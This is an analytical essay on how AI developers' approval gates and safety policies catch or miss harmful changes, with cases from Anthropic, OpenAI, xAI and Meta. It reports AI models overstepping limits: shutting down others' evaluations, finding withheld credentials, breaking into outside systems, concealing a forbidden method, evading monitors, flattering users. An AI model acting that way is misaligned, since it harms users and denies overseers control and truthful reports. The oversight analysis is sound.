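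A standard can easily slip over a series of AI updates. Suppose reviewers approve any new model whose rate of harmful answers is at most a tenth higher than the current model's. No single increase looks alarming, but after eight updates the rate could have more than doubled. Reviewers would notice this if they compared each model with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

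NASA kept its constraint but repeatedly waived it. An AI developer can also rewrite the criterion, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The evidence in Anthropic's case is stated policy, which shows what the company has promised but not how its reviewers behave.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, governs how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. It originally consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause. Version 3.0 changed this, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

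| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Protection of model weights against theft by states | Required at a later capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| If competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts with strict requirements and may lower them | Anthropic starts with looser ones and raises them if others do or if it has a clear lead |
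| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | Could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Public account of risk | Reports on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

Existing safeguards stayed in force, including those against chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its competitors do. If a competitor has a safeguard that works better and costs about the same, Anthropic will also try to match it. The roadmap's goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic will grade its own progress toward them.

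In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights to be "currently not possible".

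These reasons rest on an argument about competition: if Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, they would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Critics consider the revised policy a weaker promise. Under the earlier commitment to pause, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A Risk Report in which Anthropic judges the risk unacceptable but justifies the release is unlikely to have the same effect. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may now loosen theirs without adding Risk Reports. Anthropic also sets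 its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Version 3.0 required outside review only in narrow circumstances.

Some people also felt misled because they had taken the old commitment to be firm, though it had always been conditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Readers still disagree about how strong the commitment was.

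Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would break. Their judgment about honesty is reasonable, but it does not restore the gate's power to stop a release. They agree with the critics that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

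Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, according to its log (Anthropic, 2026), but versions 3.1 to 3.3 did not restore the commitment to pause. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but did not require it to. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly answers the complaint about self-assessment. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

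### When a competitor releases first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, has a similar exception. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

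These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to copy a rival, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause alone is not evidence that OpenAI has relaxed anything, and the company canceled the release of Astra 6.1 on safety grounds.

Such clauses are a problem because every company can use them. Suppose the first release of a dangerous model without safeguards creates a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each further release adds 0.2 percentage points. Three other developers can each truthfully say that their release adds little, but the four releases together create a 1.6% risk. If each developer only has to be slightly more careful than the least careful competitor, that competitor sets the standard for the industry.

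The opposite policy also has a drawback. A developer that holds back alone prevents only its own 0.2 points and may lose customers and influence. Whether it should hold back depends partly on how much safer its position at the front makes the industry. Anthropic assumes that its own presence there helps a great deal, which is plausible but hard to measure, and the company has an interest in believing it.

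### Replacing the reviewers at Meta

Organisations can also keep a criterion and change who applies it. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously checked new features and updates, including algorithm changes, for risks to privacy, to children and from harmful content. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would confirm that it had met them.

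Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audits those decisions, and that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues. NPR's and Meta's accounts may both be true if nine in ten of Meta's changes are low-risk. However, the documents NPR saw showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Small changes in those areas could still be low-risk, so the dispute is about how Meta decides which changes are low-risk. Neither NPR's report, which was based on leaked plans, nor Meta's statement shows how many harmful changes got through before or after the automation.

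Automation could strengthen the gate. Suppose 100 harmful changes arrive in a year, and overloaded reviewers catch 50 of them. If automation cut their workload by 90%, they might catch 80% of the harmful changes that reach them. If the questionnaire wrongly marks 20 of the 100 as low-risk and the automated process catches none of those, the reviewers will still stop 64 of the other 80. If it wrongly marks 50, they will stop only 40. In this example, the new process stops more harmful changes than the old one as long as the questionnaire wrongly marks no more than 37 of them as low-risk.

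The product team strongly influences that number because it answers the questions. A team that wants to launch soon may describe its change as routine, which has much the same effect as choosing a lenient ethics board. Audits would catch this only if the auditors examined the changes directly rather than relying on the team's answers.

### Telling erosion from revision

Criteria sometimes need to change. If staff find that 50 questions in a safety test have wrong answer keys, they should correct the test even if a model is waiting for approval. To tell such a revision from erosion, it helps to ask whether the organisation changed the criterion because of evidence about risk or because the criterion was blocking, or about to block, something the organisation wanted to do.

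| Change | Had the criterion begun to bind? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| NASA waives the O-ring constraint six times | Yes, it applied to every flight | NASA judged that the joint had enough margin |
| Anthropic lengthens the interval between evaluations from three months to six (October 2024) | Yes, the latest evaluations were three days late | Rushed evaluations are of lower quality |
| Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes (March 2025) | Apparently not | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
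| Anthropic drops the commitment to pause (February 2026) | Nearly | Ambiguous tests, politics and the limits of acting alone |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make the case that it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic seems to have loosened the criterion just as it was starting to constrain the company. But it had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by such models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

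Only the first of Anthropic's reasons concerns evidence about risk, and it does not support a looser rule. A company that can no longer show that its models are safe normally has reason to be more cautious, and Anthropic did apply its stricter safeguards as a precaution when test results were unclear. The case for dropping the pause depends mainly on the other two reasons, which concern the disadvantages of caution and whether it would achieve anything.

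Such reasons can still be legitimate, because Chow's rule justifies approving riskier changes when waiting would do more harm. But a developer that relaxes a criterion for such reasons is choosing to accept more risk, and should say so. Anthropic largely did when it announced that it would no longer promise to stop. NASA's decision was different, because its engineers and managers had come to believe that the joint was safe enough.

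The timing of a rule change does not by itself show why the rule was changed, because people rarely examine a rule until they have trouble meeting it. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for the first time. In the same month, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that its stricter security standard had to cover, a revision it called minor. The company may have lowered the requirement in order to meet it, or it may have noticed that the requirement was unrealistic only when staff tried to meet it.

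A longer record of revisions is more informative because evidence about risk should sometimes lead to stricter criteria. If a developer's revisions all loosen its criteria, it is probably responding to something other than that evidence, unless its first version was far too cautious. Anthropic's log includes changes in both directions. It would also help to record whether the change awaiting approval would have passed under the old criterion. If it would have failed, reviewers can ask what new evidence makes it acceptable now, and it will be clear if the reason given is the need to launch.

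## What approval gates for AI changes have caught and missed

AI developers have published a handful of accounts of how they reviewed, or failed to review, particular changes. In some cases, reviewers saw a harmful change and approved it. In others, someone put a change into effect without waiting for a review, or nobody realised there was anything to review. More skilful reviewers can prevent only the first kind of failure, because the other changes never reach them.

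| Change | Review and verdict | What followed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI updates GPT-4o, April 2025 | Tests, a user trial and expert testers; approved | OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later | Wrong verdict |
| Someone at xAI edits Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Had to pass code review, but did not | Grok brought up South African politics unprompted | Gate bypassed |
| Anthropic gives its staff Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | 24 hours of testing; approved | A few dozen significant incidents | Review too limited |
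| Anthropic releases Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Extensive testing; restricted to selected partners | Partners used it to find security flaws | None in the verdict |
| A setting turns off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | None | 133 million unfiltered exchanges | Never sent to a gate |

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

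The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

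OpenAI also tested the combined model, so judging the parts separately was only part of the problem. The model generally did well on standard tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nothing in the process measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

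The company therefore had to choose between good figures and a few testers' unease. It relied on the figures, mainly because of the users' reactions, and has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the model partly to earn them. A model that flatters people can score well in both training and the trial for the same reason, so the trial was not an independent check for flattery.

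By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. Until then, it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process.

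Under the new rule, reviewers could have blocked the April update based on testers' doubts alone. Whether the rule makes decisions more accurate in general depends on how often testers also doubt sound updates. If one update in ten is faulty, and testers doubt 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, an update they doubt has a 47% chance of being faulty. If they doubt half of the sound ones, the chance is only 15%. The April warning stands out because the launch failed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but did not mention in its account how many of the others had also felt slightly off to testers.

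### The edit to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 am on the 14th, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's code review process for prompt changes.

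Something similar had happened in February, when an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's co-founders said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

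xAI's reviewers gave no verdict in either case, so neither is evidence about how well they judge changes. Both cases concern the share of changes that reach reviewers. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful changes they see, but a quarter of harmful changes bypass review, the gate stops only 60% of all harmful changes. The changes that bypass review are also likely to be worse than average, because someone who expects a rejection has the most to gain from avoiding review.

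Changes can bypass approval by accident. Nobody intended Jarmak's scripts to skip the human approval queue. A log of the queue's decisions would not have shown that they could, because changes that skip the queue are not logged there.

### A 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as it had passed the tests run during training. Early results suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be far more capable than earlier models, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's systems. So in February 2026, Anthropic held it back from tools such as Claude Code for a 24-hour review, the company's first review of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the review in unusual detail.

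A team of specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), interpretability (how it works internally) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. They used an automated auditor to put the model through simulated situations and checked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and the security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders read a single recommendation based on these assessments and approved internal use. Staff got access on 24 February.

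The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing coherent goals of its own. The model refused to steal its own weights, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes made up steps in its work.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to end a particular evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's. Another version posted a user's material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Several times, the model searched a computer's memory and found credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In rare cases, it also hid what it had done. For example, after obtaining the answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, it reasoned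 that its own answer should not be too accurate.

Anthropic says it was not aware of this level of risk when it approved internal use. The worst behaviour tended to occur in long working sessions, which were hard for the automated auditor to imitate. Limiting access to a small group kept the test safe but meant the model was tested on fewer kinds of task. With only 24 hours, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures.

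A longer review might still have missed some of the behaviour because it was so rare. Concealment occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 interactions would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and a 95% chance would require about 300,000 interactions. The test interactions would also have to resemble real work.

During training, the model had sometimes taken loosely similar shortcuts, such as getting round network restrictions to download data that helped with a task. Staff were somewhat concerned but could not tell whether it would behave this way in real use. As with GPT-4o, the reviewers had a vague warning alongside a set of clearer, reassuring results.

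It is debatable whether the approval was wrong. Anthropic thinks the risk was manageable, found the model very useful and plans to repeat the review for future models. It describes the review as a coarse check on the most acute dangers, and the review's verdict on those may have been right. But the review did not find the most concerning behaviour, which monitoring found after approval. Anthropic then changed the model's training, so monitoring made the approval much safer.

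Anthropic had also checked the model's simulated training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), this check found numerous flaws, which staff fixed before training began. The model's behaviour in training later showed that the check had missed others. Anthropic has not measured what share of the flaws it catches. Still, this is one of the few documented cases of a check catching many flaws before a change took effect.

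### Keeping Mythos Preview from general release

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. The company's tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Both attackers and defenders could use this ability, so the company gave access only to a limited set of partners and restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

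Anthropic had concluded under its formal safety policy that catastrophic risks remained low, and it states that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. People stopped a release that the written criteria would have allowed. This counts in favour of their judgment, but it also means that the outcome depended on who was making the decision.

The verdict cannot be checked directly because nobody can observe what would have happened after a general release, but the results of the defensive work give it some support. Partners using the model through Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Attackers with the same model could presumably have found many of them too. The restriction also gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards. Anthropic later released a model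 in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5 has added safeguards for general use (Anthropic, 2026).

In another documented case, OpenAI decided not to release Astra 6.1 after testing it. Both cases involved whole models with conspicuous results. There is no comparable public record of reviewers stopping ordinary prompt edits or small updates, which are far more common.

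Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview may well have been right, but for about two weeks the company did not fully enforce it. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for purposes outside their assigned work. During those two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

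### Eleven months without biological filters

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 in its *Risk Report*, and The Next Web reported on it.

The cause was a setting, intended only for internal use, that switched off both the filters and the logging, so the traffic never reached reviewers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

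Approval gates exist to stop changes like removing a safeguard for 50,000 people. But nobody seems to have proposed the removal as a change, so there was nothing to approve or reject. Anthropic had another chance to notice the gap in February 2026, when it published its first Risk Report. The report left out the contractors' platforms, so it could have been right about every system it covered and still missed the problem.

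After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had typed during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test conversations. They found a few that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

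This makes serious harm unlikely, but staff read only conversations that the model had flagged, so the check cannot show how many dangerous ones the model missed. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Other changes that nobody chose to make

The August report describes several more failures of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights repeated cases in which Anthropic exposed its models' chain of thought to grading. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it then does.

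Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidentally training against a model's chain of thought gives a misleading picture of how current models behave. Staff might see a model do something harmful and wrongly conclude from its reasoning that the harm was unintentional. Redwood Research does not consider these accidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company was not relying much on the chain of thought in its risk assessments. Even so, an accidental change to training can weaken evidence that reviewers will use at later gates.

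Anthropic found that agents with access to sensitive resources had been running without monitoring or restrictions. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended.

The most serious accident of this type gave models access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The outside partner that built the tests told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic would surely have wanted to decide whether a model with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off could have internet access, but it didn't know the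 models had it.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in pre-release model reviews. The models had explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

Release reviews can also miss models that a developer never releases. The August report revealed an internal system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it and has not run the full set of pre-release tests on it. The company does have a review process for internal deployment, but the case of Mythos Preview had shown that a short review can miss a lot.

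### METR's second opinion

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports, which gives a rare chance to compare two sets of reviewers on the same question. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

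Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Ethics boards also often agree on a verdict for different reasons, but for AI systems the reasons affect how long the verdict will hold. If the risk is low because of safeguards, a more capable model may also be safe behind them, but if it is low because the model's ability is limited, the verdict could be out of date after the next training run.

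The agreement is also weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they would probably have missed anything Anthropic had missed. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked the review.

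METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research dangerously. Anthropic had reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 had been low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company's rules call for more caution.

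### How much reviewers of AI systems agree

There are very few figures on how well people agree when they judge AI systems for release. In one case, two evaluators of a language-model application agreed with a kappa of 0.36. This is close to the 0.34 for NeurIPS committees in 2021, but one pair of evaluators can't show what is normal, and the NeurIPS figure is for whole committees, not individuals.

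Larger groups have contributed to some decisions, but not in a way that measures their reliability. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer settle the question. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

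People who use a model every day know things about it that a test cannot capture, so asking them was sensible. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if all 16 had agreed, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed without making that result surprising. They also all worked for the same company, which would have faced extra obligations if they had said yes, so a larger survey of its staff could have had the same bias.

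### What never gets published

These cases cannot show how often approval gates fail, because they are not a random sample. Nobody writes about a routine bad prompt edit that reviewers stop, or about a harmful change they approve if nobody notices the harm. The reported cases are therefore mostly failures that somebody noticed, with a few successes important enough to announce.

How soon a failure comes to light seems to depend heavily on whether users can see it.

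| Failure | Visible to ordinary users? | Time until the developer acted or found out |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's edited prompt | Yes | About a day |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Yes | Two to three days |
| Contractors' access to Mythos Preview and other models | No | Several weeks |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | No | About seven months |
| Missing biological filters | No | Eleven months |

This set of cases is small and leaves out failures that are still undiscovered, so the true delays for hidden failures are probably longer than those in the table.

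Published failures can also make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose company A lets four harmful changes through in a year, finds them all and reports them. Company B lets 20 through, finds two and reports those. A reader who counts reports will think A's gate is half as good as B's, even though it let through a fifth as many harmful changes. Anthropic accounts for much of the evidence here, partly because of how much it discloses. The August report slightly improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected it to reveal them all.

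Developers also choose what to leave out. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the August report using internal messages and documents. The model's review, which Anthropic published, criticised the company for redacting an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but the redactions mean readers have to take more of the conclusions on trust.

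A more thorough search can find missed incidents or give better evidence that there are no more. Anthropic first searched for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. It scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The filter or Claude could still have missed a fifth, but the wider search is better evidence that there isn't one than the earlier lack of reports.

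## How far the human evidence carries over to AI changes

Developers have published too few cases to show how often two panels would disagree about the same AI change. An estimate therefore has to draw on gates in other fields, using an argument with three premises:

1. People at other expert gates often disagree about the same case.
2. They disagree because their attention is limited, their standards differ and the evidence is thin.
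3. People who approve AI changes work under the same conditions.

If all three are true, reviewers of AI changes will probably disagree often too, though something specific to AI changes, such as better testing, could offset the shared causes.

### How inconsistent the other gates are

The strongest evidence for the first premise comes from peer review. Besides the two NeurIPS experiments, Arbuzov cites a 1981 study in which new reviewers re-rated 150 proposals submitted to the US National Science Foundation. Their ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.60 to 0.66, slightly above the figures for the NeurIPS committees.

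The evidence from ethics boards is good on the conditions they set but thinner on their verdicts, because the comparisons of verdicts are small. Stage-gate research mostly studies whether managers are biased, not whether they agree, but the truck valve experiment gives some idea of agreement. All the participants saw the same sales figures and 52% chose to continue, so two picked at random would have reached opposite decisions about half the time. Panels would probably agree more often than these individuals did.

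In all of these fields, people agree on some cases. In one study, all 14 hospitals approved the same routine protocol without revisions. People disagree mainly about which few cases to stop and what conditions to set, so those who approve AI changes will probably disagree about the same things.

### Why reviewers disagree

Differing standards have the strongest support of the three causes. Cortes and Lawrence traced half the variation in the 2014 NeurIPS scores to opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Thin evidence mattered at Sony Ericsson, where nobody could disprove an early sales forecast.

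The role of reviewers' attention is less certain. Higher volume alone did not seem to make reviewers less consistent at ICLR. Submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, but Huang estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers throughout, with no clear trend. The method may slightly underestimate disagreement, since it gave 21.9% when tested against a NeurIPS result of 26.6%. A better explanation for the steady rate is that ICLR recruited enough reviewers to keep giving most papers about four reviews. The software company that told its engineers to double their output did not expand its reviewing capacity to match.

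The second premise also doesn't account for reviewers agreeing less when automatic tests have already removed the worst changes. Under Arbuzov's formula for this effect, the correlation between two panels' scores would fall from 0.58 to about 0.53 on the remaining changes if tests as reliable as a panel removed the worst tenth.

### How well people agree about AI behaviour

Some recent studies test the third premise more directly by having several people judge the same AI output. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated the safety of a model's replies about mental health. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated AI counsellors in simulated sessions. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated how models responded to a user whose delusions grew worse.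 *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a survey of such studies, also includes a case in which people checked whether the tasks in a test of web agents were ambiguous or wrongly categorised.

| What people judged | Reliability of a single rater |
|---|---|
| Faults in the tasks of a web-agent test | 0.83 (kappa) |
| How far a model had recognised the user's delusions | 0.82 |
| The same models, on a scale for "interpretation" | 0.51 |
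| Safety of replies about mental health, overall | 0.27 |
| The same replies, on boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 |
| AI counsellors' skills, on five scales | 0.03 to 0.26 |

People agreed well when they had something specific to look for, but poorly when they had to judge how good or safe a reply was. The psychiatrists disagreed systematically because they worked from different clinical frameworks. On some questions, a high score from one tended to go with low scores from the others. More careful reading would not have removed this disagreement.

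If two panels each averaged the scores of three such psychiatrists, the panels' scores would correlate at about 0.52, close to the NeurIPS figure. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the correlation would be only 0.22. However, most of these raters judged single replies or conversations, while someone approving a model update usually sees results from thousands. Totals vary less than scores for single replies, but reviewers must also decide how many bad replies are too many, and they may disagree on that too.

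*Habituation at the Gate* found evidence that reviewers scrutinize code from AI agents less as they gain experience reviewing it. The share they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, although the changes had not become smaller and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did, which makes it less likely that the rise was due to agents improving. But reviewers might have learned to give agents tasks they do well, so the rise doesn't prove that scrutiny weakened.

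OpenAI had only thin evidence about sycophancy when it approved the GPT-4o update, because it had no test for that behavior. The third premise therefore seems largely true, at least for judgments that no clear rule settles.

### What is different about AI changes

Gates on AI changes also differ from the older gates in ways that could make the comparison too pessimistic or too optimistic. Some differences affect agreement, and others affect accuracy or the damage a mistake does.

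| Feature of AI changes | Agreement between panels | Accuracy | Damage from a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Higher on what they measure | Higher on what they measure | Same |
| Staged rollout | Little effect | Higher if reviewers wait for the results | Lower |
| Rollback | Little effect | Little effect | Lower if someone notices the fault |
| No fixed quota | Could go either way | Probably higher | Same |
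| Fast-growing volume | Probably lower | Lower | Higher if fewer people watch for faults |
| Reviewers employed by the developer | Probably higher | Probably lower | Same |
| Systems that can recognise a test | Higher | Lower | Higher if the fault stays hidden |
| Interacting changes | Probably lower | Lower | Higher, because they are harder to undo |
| Harms that cannot be undone | Little effect | Little effect | Much higher |

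A staged rollout gives reviewers evidence that a journal or an ethics board rarely has. If a product handles a million sessions a day and 1% of them get the new version, a fault that appears once in 1,000 sessions will show up about ten times on the first day, but one that appears once in a million sessions will take about 100 days to show up.

A quota is one source of arbitrary rejections, but it also makes committees roughly equally strict. Without one, two panels may rank the changes in the same order and still disagree about which to approve because one is stricter.

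Two of the unfavourable features can make panels agree more. Reviewers who work for the same developer may all be lenient towards the kinds of change their company values. In Arbuzov's model, if half of the variation in each panel's scores reflects real differences in risk and half is error specific to that panel, the panels' scores correlate at 0.50 with each other and 0.71 with the real risk. If real differences make up 40% of the variation, a shared bias 30% and panel-specific error 30%, the correlation between panels rises to 0.70, but the correlation with the real risk falls to 0.63.

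A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would have a similar effect, since every panel would see the same misleadingly good results. Evidence from peer review can't show how large this problem is, because a manuscript doesn't change depending on who reads it.

Reviewers who read each change carefully can still miss how changes interact. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent that can propose revisions to itself. Reviewers who acted out possible failures found that approving one out-of-date proposal would have silently undone another change that had already tightened a limit on losses. According to *AllPath*, no test on past market data would have revealed this. If a team makes 20 changes in a week, 190 pairs could interact, and a reviewer who judges changes one at a time will consider none of them.

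### An estimate for rare rejections

Developers presumably block only a small share of changes, and rare verdicts were the hardest to repeat in the NeurIPS results. As a simple model of this, suppose two panels separately score the same changes for risk, and each blocks the riskiest 3%. The scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and correlate at 0.58, about as well as the two NeurIPS committees' average scores did in 2021.

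Each panel then blocks a change if its score is more than 1.88 standard deviations above the mean. Both scores exceed that line for about 0.74% of changes, so

share of blocks repeated = 0.0074 / 0.03 = 0.25

A second panel would block only one in four of the changes the first panel blocked. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

| Share of changes each panel blocks | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.58 | Correlation 0.8 | Blocking at random |
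|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | 25% | 45% | 3% |
| 10% | 22% | 38% | 56% | 10% |
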